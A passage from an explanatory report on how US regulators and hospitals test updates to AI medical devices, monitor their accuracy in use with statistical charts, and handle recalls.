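| Baseline | Those acceptable compared with the original | 77.9 | 74.9 | 84.5 |
| BAC | Those acceptable compared with all approved versions, within an error allowance | 77.8 | 79.9 | 82.5 |
| BABR | As BAC, with more allowance after proven progress | 77.7 | 79.9 | 82.5 |

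When proposals slowly got worse, Reset approved about nine updates and lost 7 points, although the margin for each update was only 5 points. Baseline avoided this but did badly when the quality of proposals rose and fell. The original version in that scenario was weak, so nearly every later version looked acceptable by comparison. As a result, Baseline approved about 42 updates, many of them worse than the version they replaced. Only BAC and BABR did well in both scenarios.

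These results come from a fairly simple simulation in which the patient population usually stays the same and every test uses newly collected data. In one further scenario, conditions kept changing, so versions that were worse on average looked better for a while. BAC then averaged 68.7 per cent sensitivity, compared with 71.2 per cent for never updating. Feng and colleagues advise against using their policies unless the ranking of versions is reasonably stable. This is a serious limitation because changing conditions are one of the main reasons to update a device.

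### Testing on the same patients again

New medical test data are often hard to get, so companies want to reuse their test sets, according to FDA's research page *Performance Evaluation Methods for Evolving Artificial Intelligence (AI)-Enabled Medical Devices*. But the results of one test can influence the design of the next version, as could have happened with Fibresolve. In the extreme case, a version could give the right answer for every patient in the test set and the wrong answer for everyone else. In an experiment described on FDA's page, researchers repeatedly retrained several kinds of model and tested them on the same small set. The measured performance rose well above the true performance.

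One remedy is to limit what developers learn from each test. A method called Thresholdout does this by adding random noise to the results. In FDA's experiment, this made the measured performance less biased but also less certain.

Feng, Pennello and colleagues (2022), in *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse*, go further and tell developers only whether an update passed. The developer's next step can then depend on the test patients only through a series of yes-or-no answers. Each possible history of passes and failures leads to its own test, which makes 1,023 possible tests for ten updates. If the permitted error is spread over all of them, the total risk stays within the limit whichever path the developer takes.

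Splitting the allowed error rate equally would leave about 0.005 per cent for each test, which would block many good updates. Feng, Pennello and colleagues, several of whom work at FDA, instead pass a successful test's share on to later tests and account for how similar successive versions are. In their experiments, this method approved substantially more good updates while still controlling errors.

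In *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026) measured how often developers accept false improvements. They had a language model propose up to eight changes at a time, over 200 rounds, to a program that identifies types of forest. With a reused test set of 2,000 examples, up to 20.7 per cent of the updates that common methods accepted brought no real improvement. A method that revealed only whether it accepted each update, and allowed for every possible history of those decisions, accepted no false improvements in 30 runs.

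False improvements did little damage overall in this case because the real gains greatly outweighed them. The simplest method, which always took the best-scoring change, made 75 false promotions but ended with an average gain of 7.04 points, against 7.02 for the strict method. This result is less reassuring for a medical device, because patients use every version along the way and a mature device may have few large gains left.

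The other remedy is to use new data each time. Sun and colleagues do this through simulation for AI systems that run statistical tests, such as deciding whether a generic drug is equivalent to the original. They finalise each new version before generating its test data, so the developer cannot tailor the version to the data. When they used one fixed set of simulated studies instead, versions with too high an error rate passed in 20 per cent of runs, compared with none when they used new data. In a second task, deciding whether to launch new features in an app, the fixed set worked just as well because it happened to cover the situations in which the bad updates failed. They suggest using the method with change plans, but simulating realistic patients is much harder than simulating measurements from a drug study.

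### What strict rules cost

The main drawback of strict rules is delay, as the last column of the table shows. When the company retrained its model on growing data, all the policies that allowed updates ended at about 95 per cent sensitivity. But BAC and BABR took longer to reach that level and averaged 82.5 per cent along the way, against 92.2 per cent for approving everything. That gap of almost 10 points would have been substantial for patients who used the device during the delay, although the paper concludes that its policies control bio-creep without substantially reducing the ability to approve good updates.

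A reused test set also becomes less useful as the permitted error shrinks. Suppose the strict method of Sun and colleagues tests one candidate at a time on 2,000 cases, and each candidate disagrees with the current version in 10 per cent of them. By their formula, the first update needs a real improvement of about 2.3 percentage points to pass reliably. The twentieth, if five earlier updates have passed, needs about 4.8. Improvements usually get smaller as a product matures, so updates may stop passing long before the developer runs out of ways to improve the product.

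Small subgroups make it harder to show that an update hasn't eroded performance. Zhang and colleagues tested updates to a program that reads handwritten digits, with a tolerance of 3 points for each digit but only 35 to 37 test examples of each. Every update they tested failed, including a set of updates that averaged 95.7 per cent accuracy, against 94.8 per cent for the original program. With the cautious test they used, even a version that scored the same as the old one would need about 6,700 examples of each digit to pass. Other tests need fewer, but a hospital device with a 3-point tolerance for every age group and scanner would face the same difficulty.

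A company can check fewer cases by concentrating on those where the old and new versions disagree. If they disagree about 2 per cent of scans, their accuracy cannot differ by more than 2 percentage points, whatever the correct diagnoses are. Balachandran uses this to approve some updates without establishing any correct answers, and otherwise checks only a sample of the disagreements. In tests on text, document and image classifiers, 56 per cent of harmless updates needed no checking, and the rest needed a median of 327 checked cases instead of 2,906. *Data reuse enables cost-efficient randomized trials of medical AI models* (2025) applies a similar idea to clinical trials. The more often the old and new models would make the same decision, the fewer new patients are needed, because results from the old trial can be reused.

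Feng and colleagues suggest that automatic rules might not be enough on their own. Experts could thoroughly review a device every couple of years, and the company could use automatic rules for updates in between.

### What a regulator would need to see

FDA has already dealt with devices that go through many versions. *Performance evaluation methods for improvements at post-market* lists several versions of Transpara, which analyses breast images, and finds that FDA accepted retrospective data for improvements to devices on the market. Under a change plan, FDA might not see the results for each version, because the company keeps them in its quality system.

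Even a full list of test scores could hide a decline if the test patients also changed. *Learning, Potential, and Retention*, by Burgon, Sahiner and colleagues (2026), who work at FDA, recommends testing old and new versions on both old and new data. Suppose the accuracy figures were as follows:

| | Old test patients | New test patients |
|---|---|---|
| Old version | 80% | 88% |
| New version | 76% | 85% |

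The new version is worse on both groups of patients, but a company that tested each version only on the patients available at the time would report a rise from 80 to 85 per cent. The score rose only because the new patients were easier. Burgon and colleagues call the 3-point loss on the new patients negative "learning". "Potential" measures how much harder the new data are for the old version, and is minus 8 points here. "Retention" measures how well the new version does on earlier test sets, and is 76 per cent here. In one of their simulations with chest X-rays, the score was highest when the patients were least challenging, so that score was partly a result of the test data.

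Two versions of a yes-or-no classifier could both be right for 85 per cent of patients and still disagree about 30 per cent of them. *RADE* (2026), a framework for managing language-model systems, recommends reporting how often the outcome changes between versions and testing each update on both a permanent set of cases and a new one. Someone should examine the cases where the outcome changed, although a change is not necessarily a fault.

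To notice erosion before it showed up in use, a regulator would need each version's test results alongside those of the original, the latest version and the best one so far, broken down by relevant patient group. The company would have to keep old versions working and old test sets intact. The regulator would also need to know how many updates had failed and how often the company had used each test set, since a pass after 19 failures is much weaker evidence than a pass at the first attempt. FDA's guidance asks companies to record failures, but a public label that gives only current performance would not show this history. Someone would still have to decide how much total decline is acceptable, and FDA lists the acceptable amount of change among its unanswered questions.

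## How performance is monitored in use

Drift can make software less accurate even when nobody has updated it, so testing updates does not protect patients from it. *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Radiological Data Monitoring Using Statistical Process Control* cites research on 32 datasets from four industries, in which 91 per cent of machine learning models got worse as they aged. Results from a mix of industries are only a rough guide to medicine, but they suggest that decline is common enough to look for.

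In post-market monitoring, a team chooses a measure of performance, such as sensitivity, and collects the software's inputs and results, along with what later happened to the patients. It compares the latest figures with a baseline from a period when the software was working well. If the difference is large enough, the team raises an alarm, looks for the cause, decides what to do and carries on monitoring.

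Performance figures vary even when nothing is wrong. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement*, an overview of monitoring methods, borrows terms from industrial quality control to distinguish common-cause variation, which is due to chance, from special-cause variation, which comes from a real change such as a new scanner. A good alarm is triggered by special causes and rarely by chance. After an alarm, the developer, clinicians, IT staff and statisticians usually have to work out the cause together. The cause may lie outside the software. If a new scanner setting makes the images too dark, for example, correcting the setting is better than retraining the model.

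### Four things to watch

A hospital can monitor the software's input data, its results, how clinicians use those results, and what happens to patients.

Inputs are quick to check because nobody has to wait for a diagnosis. For the lung-scan classifier, the hospital could track patients' ages, the make of scanner and the brightness of the images. *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* tested three ways of detecting changed inputs, partly on X-rays from the period when COVID-19 emerged. In these tests, monitoring performance alone was a poor way to notice such changes, and detection depended heavily on the number of images. An alarm about inputs shows only that the data have changed, and the change may be harmless. Checking inputs also misses some harmful changes. For example, if new guidelines alter which nodules doctors should investigate, the right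 answer changes even though the scans look the same.

The software's results are just as quick to collect, but errors can cancel out in the totals. Suppose the classifier reads scans from 1,000 patients, of whom 100 have cancer. At first it flags 90 patients with cancer and 90 without. Later it flags 80 with cancer and 100 without. The total is 180 both times, so a chart of flagged patients would stay flat while missed cancers doubled from 10 to 20.

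Outcomes such as biopsy results show whether the software was right. They are the best evidence and the hardest to get.

Clinicians' behaviour matters because patients' care depends on what clinicians do with a result. A hospital might count how often radiologists dismiss the software's marks. If they dismiss fewer, the marks may have improved, or the radiologists may have stopped checking them. Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026) reports a related warning from Marcus Schabacker, head of ECRI, a US non-profit that evaluates medical technology. A hospital can require a clinician to look at every X-ray, but to find out how often the clinician catches a serious error, it has to audit the human check as well as the software.

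### Telling a real fall from chance

Suppose a device's sensitivity falls from 90 to 80 per cent at a hospital that confirms 50 cases of the disease each month. The device will then miss an average of 10 cases a month instead of 5, but the monthly number varies so much by chance that the change can be hard to spot. At the old sensitivity, the device would miss 8 or more cases in about one month in eight. At the new sensitivity, it would miss 8 or fewer in about three months in ten. A month with 8 misses, a measured sensitivity of 84 per cent, could plausibly occur at either level.

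The hospital could raise an alarm whenever the device misses 12 cases in a single month. This would cause a false alarm about once every 26 years. But after a fall in the device's performance, the alarm would have only a 29 per cent chance of going off each month.

A cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, does better by adding up the evidence from month to month. Its formula is:

S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + x_t − k)

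Here x_t is the number of cases the device missed in month t, and k is the number of misses allowed each month. The running total, S, starts at zero, and the hospital raises an alarm when S exceeds a threshold, h. Because S cannot drop below zero, a long run of good months does not hide a later decline.

A sensible k lies between the 5 misses expected before the fall and the 10 expected after it. The table uses k = 7 and h = 6, and the fall happens at the start of month 4.

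| Month | True sensitivity | Misses out of 50 | Calculation | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 4 | 0 + 4 − 7 = −3 | 0 |
| 2 | 90% | 8 | 0 + 8 − 7 = 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 90% | 5 | 1 + 5 − 7 = −1 | 0 |
| 4 | 80% | 9 | 0 + 9 − 7 = 2 | 2 |
| 5 | 80% | 10 | 2 + 10 − 7 = 5 | 5 |
| 6 | 80% | 9 | 5 + 9 − 7 = 7 | 7 (alarm) |

The device never misses 12 cases in one month, so the single-month rule would not have raised an alarm by the end of month 6. On average, this chart takes about 2.9 months to detect the fall, compared with 3.5 for the single-month rule, and it gives about half as many false alarms. The difference in detection time is larger for smaller declines. If sensitivity fell only to 85 per cent, the chart would take about nine months and the single-month rule about 16.

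Even a good chart takes time to detect a problem, and the delay harms patients. In this example, the device misses about 15 additional cases before a typical alarm. A hospital with only 10 confirmed cases a month would need five months to collect as much evidence as this one collects in a month, so it could easily wait more than a year for an alarm.

Lowering h would trigger the alarm sooner but cause more false alarms, which add up across a hospital. The chart in the example gives a false alarm about every 50 years. A hospital that ran 100 such charts, one for each of five patient groups on 20 devices, would get one about every six months. If staff investigate too many false alarms, they may stop taking alarms seriously.

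### Tests of the method

FDA scientists Prathapan, Samala and colleagues measured this trade-off in *Quantifying input data drift in medical machine learning models by detecting change-points*. They used a two-sided version of the chart, with one running total for increases and another for decreases, and simulated a drop in a performance measure from 0.86 to 0.83, small compared with the measure's normal day-to-day variation. One setting detected the drop after 26.5 days on average and gave a false alarm about every 404 days. A much stricter setting gave a false alarm only every 8,197 days but took 184 days to detect the drop.

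Prathapan and colleagues also ran a cancer-detection model on real mammograms, using 100 examinations a day, and simulated a hospital starting to apply a noise-reducing filter to its images. The filter raised the model's specificity from 83.7 to 87.6 per cent. With one setting, the chart detected this change in about four days, with a false alarm about every 990 days. The filter could have made the model miss more cancers despite the higher specificity, but the experiment could not show whether it did, because all the examinations came from patients without cancer. They monitored specificity because screening finds so few cancers, even in a very large collection of images. A single hospital, with fewer images, would have the same problem.

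A later study, *Detecting Performance Drift in AI Models for Medical Image Analysis* (Prathapan, Samala and colleagues, 2026), avoided the need for diagnoses by tracking the share of examinations that the model called negative. It detected a fairly large, sudden shift in this share in five days on average, and raised a false alarm about once every 293 days. But a steady share does not prove that the model is still accurate, as the example of the 180 flagged patients shows.

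For the chart to work, the hospital also has to estimate normal performance from an initial period in which the software works properly. If the software performs badly from the first day, bad performance will look normal on the chart. This is a good reason to test the software locally before relying on the chart.

Declines that affect only some patients are harder to detect. *KAISEN* (2026) used a CUSUM chart to compare a clinical risk model's errors for patients with Medicaid or no insurance with its errors for commercially insured patients. It introduced artificial shifts into 48 runs. With the lowest alarm threshold, the chart detected 41 of them, after the model had scored about 1,800 patients on average. With the highest threshold, it detected 38, after about 3,400 patients, but false alarms were about five times rarer. These averages exclude undetected shifts, so they understate how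 many patients a faulty model could affect.

### When outcomes mislead

The worked example assumed that the hospital learned of every case of the disease soon after the scan. In practice, the hospital may discover a missed tumour only when the patient returns with symptoms a year later. An alarm based on such cases reflects how the software performed a year ago, and the manufacturer may have released two updates since then.

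Hospitals also tend to follow up the patients the software flagged. Suppose 100 patients have cancer and the classifier flags 90. Doctors confirm those 90 by biopsy, but only 5 of the 10 missed cancers are found within a year. The hospital then knows of 95 cancers, and measured sensitivity is 95 per cent instead of 90. If true sensitivity falls to 80 per cent, the hospital learns of the 80 flagged cancers and 10 of the 20 missed ones, and measured sensitivity is 89 per cent. Measured sensitivity has fallen by only 6 points when true sensitivity has fallen by 10, and the new figure is close to what the manufacturer may have advertised.

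*Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* proposes that, when software reports normal X-rays without a radiologist, radiologists check it by reading a random sample of the scans it called normal. The usual audits compare a radiologist's report with a second opinion, so they cannot be used when no radiologist writes the report. Checking a sample takes a lot of radiologists' time. If 2 per cent of the scans called normal contain a missed disease, radiologists have to read 1,000 of them to find about 20 misses.

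Warnings create a different problem, because a useful warning may prevent the event it predicted. Suppose 100 patients in a hospital would deteriorate without treatment, and the software correctly warns doctors about 80 of them. Treatment prevents 50 of those 80 from deteriorating. The records then show 50 patients who deteriorated, of whom the software had flagged 30, so its sensitivity appears to be 60 per cent instead of 80. The warnings for the 50 patients who did not deteriorate look like false alarms. If doctors respond better and prevent 70 of the 80 from deteriorating, apparent sensitivity drops to 33 per cent, although the software has not changed and fewer patients deteriorate.

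*Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* gives the example of a model that predicts HIV infection so that doctors can offer preventive drugs. It notes that the bias gets worse as a model does more good. One remedy is to withhold the warnings for randomly selected patients and measure the model's accuracy on them. This gives an accurate estimate, but once the warnings are part of normal care, it might deprive those patients of help. Another remedy is to monitor patients' health directly, but better nursing or a mild winter might reduce deaths, which could hide a failing model. Researchers can also use causal inference methods to estimate what would have happened without the treatment, but the estimate depends on assumptions that the hospital's data may not be able to confirm.

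*Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) treats monitoring as a series of statistical tests and lists two open problems: confirmed outcomes are scarce, and it is difficult to identify which patients a decline in performance affects.

### Monitoring several vendors' X-ray software

Most of the tests above created the drift artificially. A 2026 feasibility study, *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, came closer to everyday conditions by monitoring chest X-ray programs from several vendors on a shared platform. As each X-ray went through, the platform recorded the quality of the input and the program's results. The researchers used a CUSUM chart for each type of finding to look for "over-finding", a rise in the rate of positive results, and "under-finding", a fall in it. They tracked each vendor's program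 separately because each reports its own set of findings.

The researchers adjusted the charts for patients' age and sex, since older patients usually have more disease. They acknowledge that this may not account for every difference between patients. A bad pneumonia season could still look like over-finding, and without diagnoses, someone reading the chart cannot tell the two apart.

Short data retention also limited the study. The platform kept raw data for only 30 days, and the researchers extracted the second site's data after that, so they could report on inputs and results at only one site. This matters for regulation because a hospital that deletes its records after a month cannot investigate a decline it discovers a year later.

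### Who has to monitor

US law puts most monitoring duties on manufacturers. Under FDA's Quality Management System Regulation, a manufacturer must gather feedback about its devices, deal with complaints and correct problems it finds. It must also report certain harms to FDA. But for most AI devices, no general rule requires the manufacturer to measure accuracy at the hospitals that use the device, or specifies how large a decline calls for action.

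FDA can require further studies as a condition of premarket approval, though very few AI devices take that route. Under Section 522 of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, it can also order a manufacturer to collect data on certain devices already on sale, including those whose failure would be reasonably likely to have serious health consequences. Paragon Health Institute's *Targeted Postmarket Surveillance* (2025) notes that FDA considers this authority limited and has acknowledged that it lacks the resources to expand such surveillance much. The Institute favours concentrating on devices whose results give objective grounds for concern. That would save money, but finding those grounds depends on someone already monitoring the devices.

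Hospitals have narrower duties. They must report deaths and serious injuries that a device may have caused or contributed to, but the FDA does not require them to check whether an AI device is still accurate. Many do some checking anyway.

Neither the manufacturer nor the hospital can easily calculate the software's sensitivity alone, because the manufacturer knows how the software works and when it changed, while the hospital has the biopsy results and the records of what happened to patients. They could share the data, but this raises questions of patient consent, privacy law and licensing, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input On Real-World Performance Of AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2025).

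### What adverse event reports miss

Part 803 of FDA's regulations governs reports of harm. A manufacturer has 30 calendar days to report after learning that its device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury, or has malfunctioned in a way that would be likely to do so if it happened again. The limit is five working days if the manufacturer has to act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to public health. A hospital has 10 working days to report a death to both FDA and the manufacturer, or a serious injury to the manufacturer. Hospitals may choose whether to report malfunctions, and doctors' private offices are exempt from the reporting duties. FDA publishes reports in its MAUDE database.

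This system suits visible failures, such as a pump stopping or a wire breaking, but AI errors often go unnoticed. If the lung classifier fails to mark a tumour and the radiologist also overlooks it, the hospital may record a late diagnosis and never connect it with the software.

Even a hospital that noticed every miss would struggle to identify a decline from individual reports. In the CUSUM example, the device missed about 5 cases a month when it was working as intended and 10 after its performance fell. Nobody could tell which 5 of those 10 patients' cases the device would previously have detected. The decline appears only in the rate, which cannot be calculated from reports of single events because they do not include the number of patients the device assessed correctly.

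The American Hospital Association's *AHA Letter to FDA on AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2025) complains that the reporting form's categories are malfunction, injury and death, with no place to describe risks specific to AI. The Association suggests adding fields for the stability of the algorithm and for differences between the training data and the patients a hospital treats. These fields would make the reports more useful, but a doctor filling in the form may not have this information, so the hospital would still need monitoring to supply it.

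In August 2026, ECRI began accepting reports of AI errors through its own reporting channel, including errors that staff catch before they reach a patient. In a survey of 124 people, mostly hospital staff responsible for quality, safety or compliance, 31 per cent had come across an AI output in the past year that they believed was wrong or misleading. Another 35 per cent were unsure whether they had, and 9 per cent said that an error had reached a patient or affected a decision about care. The survey is small, and many of the tools were note-taking programs and chatbots that FDA may not regulate as devices, so it is a poor guide to how often medical devices fail. The large share who were unsure is more informative, because it suggests that reporting will miss errors that staff do not recognise.

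### FDA's request for comment

On 30 September 2025, FDA asked the public how to measure the performance of AI devices in use. Its *Request For Public Comment* (2025) acknowledged that companies test many devices mainly on past data or fixed benchmarks, which cannot predict how a device will behave as conditions change. Its six groups of questions covered performance measures, monitoring methods, data sources, the events that should trigger further evaluation, how people use the devices, and practical barriers. FDA wanted to hear about methods that hospitals were already using at scale, and stressed that the request did not propose new policy.

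More than 100 comments arrived by the 1 December deadline, according to the trade publication MedTech Dive. Respondents mostly agreed that performance can decline after a device goes on sale. They disagreed about whether that calls for new rules and who should monitor performance.

Manufacturers generally opposed a universal monitoring requirement. AdvaMed, their largest US trade group, argued that the existing quality rules provide strong mechanisms and that duplicating them could harm safety and innovation. MedTech Dive reports that the endoscope maker Olympus also wanted FDA to rely on existing quality systems. This argument has some merit, since a manufacturer that took its duty to gather feedback seriously could build a good monitoring system under the present rules. But those rules also allow it to wait for complaints, and gradual declines in performance produce few recognisable complaints.

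The Medical Device Manufacturers Association argued that locked models may carry less risk and may need no post-market monitoring, unlike models that keep learning by themselves. This would exempt most AI devices now on sale, because they are generally locked. The argument also does not account for drift, which affects locked models too.

Hospitals wanted more monitoring but thought vendors should be responsible for it. The American Hospital Association asked FDA to set standards for vendors, including performance measures, thresholds for further evaluation and rules for informing users. It proposed that monitoring range from occasional retesting to continuous surveillance, depending on the risk. It noted that rural hospitals and others with few resources may lack the staff to monitor AI, and that many of them have not adopted AI tools for this reason. The American College of Surgeons also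 wanted vendors, rather than surgeons, to do the monitoring. It is reasonable to ask the company that sells the product to bear most of the cost, but the vendor would still need the hospitals' outcome data.

Andrea Downing of the Light Collective, a patients' rights group, wrote that AI errors can cause extra appointments, delays, confusion and distress, which the usual performance measures leave out. Dan Noyes, a healthcare AI strategist who lives with a chronic condition, wrote that approval is only the starting point for patients. He wanted hospitals to tell them when AI plays a part in their care and when someone updates the model.

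AMIA, the professional association for medical informatics, recommended continuous monitoring and sharing data between institutions, according to its *Washington Download* (2025). Sharing would help small hospitals most, because five hospitals with 10 confirmed cases a month each could together supply enough cases for the chart in the worked example. But if sensitivity fell to 80 per cent at only one of the five, the expected number of misses would rise from 5 to 6, rather than to 10 as it would if sensitivity fell at all five, and the combined chart would probably take a long time to detect the change. A shared system therefore needs to monitor each hospital as well as the total. FDA's *Methods and Tools for Effective Postmarket Monitoring* describes a research programme that includes a project on federated evaluation, in which hospitals typically test a model on their own data and share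 the results without handing over patients' records.

### What has followed

A year after the comment period closed, FDA had not imposed a general monitoring requirement. Its August 2026 discussion paper on generative AI raised post-market monitoring again, and the disagreement resumed. Vaidya (2026), in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, reports that groups representing hospitals and doctors again asked FDA to make technology companies responsible for how generative AI devices perform, arguing that the makers are best placed to evaluate them.

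FDA is also working on guidance about managing AI devices throughout their lives. It published a draft in January 2025, and *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that finishing it is a priority for the fiscal year that began in October 2026. Like the guidance on change plans, the final version would recommend practices without requiring them.

The most concrete step so far is FDA's contract with ECRI to monitor how AI devices perform in practice, which ECRI (2026) announced on 3 December. Yesil (2026), in *FDA Contracts Post-Market AI Monitoring Infrastructure*, writes that ECRI will recruit US hospitals until March 2027, analyse 12 months of data from devices in use, and publish dashboards and evaluation reports. This could give FDA its first broad view of drift across hospitals, but it will take time, and participating hospitals may be better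 at monitoring than those that don't take part.

The contract does not cover what a hospital should do while it waits for an explanation of a suspected fault. Schabacker urges hospitals to decide, before they introduce a device, who has the authority to intervene. According to Health Data Management, hospitals need someone who can override a result immediately, someone who can suspend the device across a whole unit, and someone who decides when it is safe to use again.

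## How faulty systems are corrected or withdrawn

A hospital that suspends a suspect device protects its own patients, but other hospitals may go on using the same version. To reach all of them, the manufacturer usually has to carry out a recall. FDA's *What is a Medical Device Recall?* says a recall can be either a removal, which takes the device away from where people use it, or a correction, which deals with the problem where the device is. Repairs, changed settings, new labels and warnings to patients can all count as recalls.

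### From a fault to a closed recall

Manufacturers found the problem themselves in 96 per cent of the 3,934 device recalls that began in fiscal years 2020 to 2024. The figure comes from *Medical Device Recalls* (2025) by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. Once a company knows of a fault, it assesses the hazard, works out which devices are affected, tells customers what to do, and corrects or removes the product. It can start the recall before FDA reviews its plan.

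If the company is acting to reduce a risk to health, it must report to FDA within 10 working days of starting. FDA then makes its own evaluation, which covers any injuries so far, the patients most at risk, and how likely and how serious further harm would be. On that basis it puts the recall in one of three classes:

- Class I means a reasonable probability that the device will cause serious harm to health or death. One example is a heart pump whose catheter pierced the wall of the heart.
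- Class II means that the device may cause temporary or reversible harm, or that the chance of serious harm is remote.
- Class III means that harm is unlikely, as with a wrong expiry date on a package.

Of the recalls that GAO examined, 88 per cent were class II, 9 per cent class I and 3 per cent class III. Class I is the most serious class of recall, the reverse of FDA's device classes, where class III is the riskiest.

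A fall in accuracy is hard to classify. Suppose one in ten of the people a hospital scans has lung cancer, and the classifier's sensitivity drops by 10 percentage points. The classifier then misses a tumour in one more person per 100 scanned. A missed tumour can kill, but the definitions set no numerical threshold between a remote chance and a reasonable probability, so FDA could justify either class I or class II.

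The company's recall strategy sets out whom the company will notify, whether the public needs a warning, and how the company will check that customers have acted. According to FDA's *Recalls, Corrections and Removals (Devices)*, the company may check with every customer, with as few as 2 per cent, or with none. FDA can recommend a stricter strategy, but its officials told GAO that they cannot make a company adopt one if the company began the recall itself.

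When the company believes it has corrected or recovered everything it reasonably can, it asks FDA to close the recall. FDA aims to do so within three months but missed this target for 74 per cent of the recalls it closed. Officials blamed a staff shortage, which also led them to skip many progress reports and in-person checks.

### What FDA can order

Nearly all recalls are legally voluntary, including those that a company starts after FDA tells it that its product is illegal. FDA can also formally request a recall, but the company can refuse. FDA made one such request in the five years that GAO studied.

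FDA can order a company to stop distributing a device, and to tell hospitals and health professionals to stop using it, only if it finds a reasonable probability that the device would cause serious harm or death. After giving the company the opportunity for a hearing, FDA can extend the order to a recall. It has used this power four times since Congress granted it in 1990, most recently in 1992, against a wheelchair lift, a ventilating system, a feeding pump and a disinfecting solution.

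FDA rarely orders recalls, but its power to do so may lead companies to start them voluntarily. The power applies to few cases because the legal test closely matches the definition of a class I hazard, and more than nine in ten recalls fall below that level. If a classifier had become somewhat less accurate, FDA would probably have to go to court or persuade the company to recall it.

### What a recall means for software

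A software company can send out a patch, return users to an earlier version, restrict what they use the software for, or have them switch it off. It may combine these measures, because a restriction can begin the same day while a patch takes time to write and test.

In January 2022, the Canadian company Diagnos told a customer in California to stop using version 4.7.2 of CARA, its software for analysing retinal images, because some of the AI features might lack authorisation. Diagnos recommended a rollback to version 1.2.1, the only version FDA had cleared. According to FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall* (2022), the recall involved a single copy and stayed open until June 2024. FDA recorded no fault in how version 4.7.2 performed, so the rollback restored a lawful version but not necessarily a more accurate one.

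Many patches never enter the recall system. A company need not report a change that improves a device unless the change also reduces a risk to health or remedies a violation that may present such a risk, and FDA counts a correction as a recall only if it decides that the product broke the law. Suppose the maker of the lung classifier notices that sensitivity has slipped from 90 to 87 per cent at hospitals with new scanners, and retrains the model. The company can release a routine update if it regards the change as an improvement, but has to file a report if it regards the same change as a remedy for missed cancers. The company makes the first judgement, and it has an obvious reason to prefer the routine update.

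Recalls also depend on knowing who has the faulty product. Makers of physical devices use batch numbers for this, and software makers can use version numbers. Version numbers work well if every hospital runs one of a few versions, but a company that had tuned its classifier separately for two hundred hospitals would have to find out which of those versions had the fault.

### A fault in heart-scan software

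Caption Health, a California company, sold software that estimates ejection fraction from ultrasound video. Ejection fraction is the share of blood in the heart's main pumping chamber that leaves with each beat, and doctors use it to diagnose and treat heart failure. In 2021, the company learned that version 1.2.0 was including video frames it should have left out, so it could give wrong ejection fractions and image quality scores.

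Caption Health telephoned its customers on 19 May 2021 and emailed them the next day, according to FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall Caption Interpretation Auto Ejection Fraction Software* (2021). The recall covered 15 systems in five states. The company asked users to review every ejection fraction carefully until it had updated their systems, and promised further details for each site by 24 May. Doctors could therefore keep using the software. FDA put the recall in class II, gave the cause as software design, and closed it on 31 January 2023. That was about 20 months after the first calls, close to the median of 457 business days, or about 22 months, for class II recalls that FDA had closed.

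The company issued its warning quickly once it acted, but its interim advice relied on clinicians to recognise a wrong result. They would notice an ejection fraction of 20 per cent in a patient with no symptoms, but might miss an estimate of 45 per cent when the true figure was 38. That error could affect treatment, because doctors commonly use 40 per cent as a threshold for choosing it. The advice would protect patients best where clinicians could still measure the ejection fraction themselves.

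The software used the wrong frames, so the AI model may have worked properly whenever it received the right ones. Faults outside the model are common in recalls of AI devices, which makes the recall statistics easy to misread.

### How often companies recall AI devices

*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) compared FDA's list of AI devices with its recall database in November 2024. Companies had recalled 60 of the 950 devices, in 182 recall events. Diagnostic or measurement errors accounted for 109 of these, and delays or loss of function for 44. Most of the rest involved physical or biochemical hazards.

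Other teams arrived at different totals. *Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Device Recalls* (Chen, Teng and colleagues, 2025) sorted recalls by root cause. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) studied how long devices lasted before a recall, using a dataset from *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker, Baj and colleagues, 2025). *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (Lin, Jain and colleagues, 2025) looked at an earlier, shorter list.

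| Study | Devices examined | Devices recalled | Recalls | Unit of counting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | 950 | 60 (6.3%) | 182 | Each pairing of a recall number with a device |
| Chen and colleagues | 878, all 510(k) | Not reported | 162 | Each recall, by root cause |
| Ren and colleagues | 903 | 43 (4.8%) | Not counted | Each device, once |
| Lin and colleagues | 691 | 40 (5.8%) | 113 | Each recall of a device |

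Much of the difference comes from what each study counted. If one programming error affects three scanners on the list, a count of pairings can record it three times. A device recalled many times also adds many recalls to a total but counts as only one recalled device. In Lin and colleagues' data, five devices accounted for 61 of the 113 recalls, and one of them for 27. It is less clear why Lee and colleagues found 17 more recalled devices than Ren and colleagues, whose list was only 47 devices shorter. Lee and colleagues searched about three months later, and the teams may have matched devices to recalls differently.

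Lee and colleagues found that 43.4 per cent of recall events came within 12 months of clearance. This figure alone could overstate how concentrated recalls are in the first year, because many AI devices were new and had not had time for a late recall. Using a method that allows for short follow-up, the team estimated that 96.6 per cent of devices would go without a recall for one year, 93.5 per cent for three years and 91.8 per cent for five. By these estimates, about 3.4 per cent of devices had a first recall in their first year, compared with roughly 1.6 per cent a year over the next two. Recalls are therefore more frequent in the first year even after allowing for short follow-up, which is a reason to watch new devices closely.

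At the study's end, 59.3 per cent of the AI recall events were unresolved, meaning that FDA had not closed them. A recall can stay open long after the company has fixed the fault. The share is not unusual, since GAO found that 62 per cent of recalls across all kinds of device were still ongoing. However, 20 of the AI recall events had been open for more than three years.

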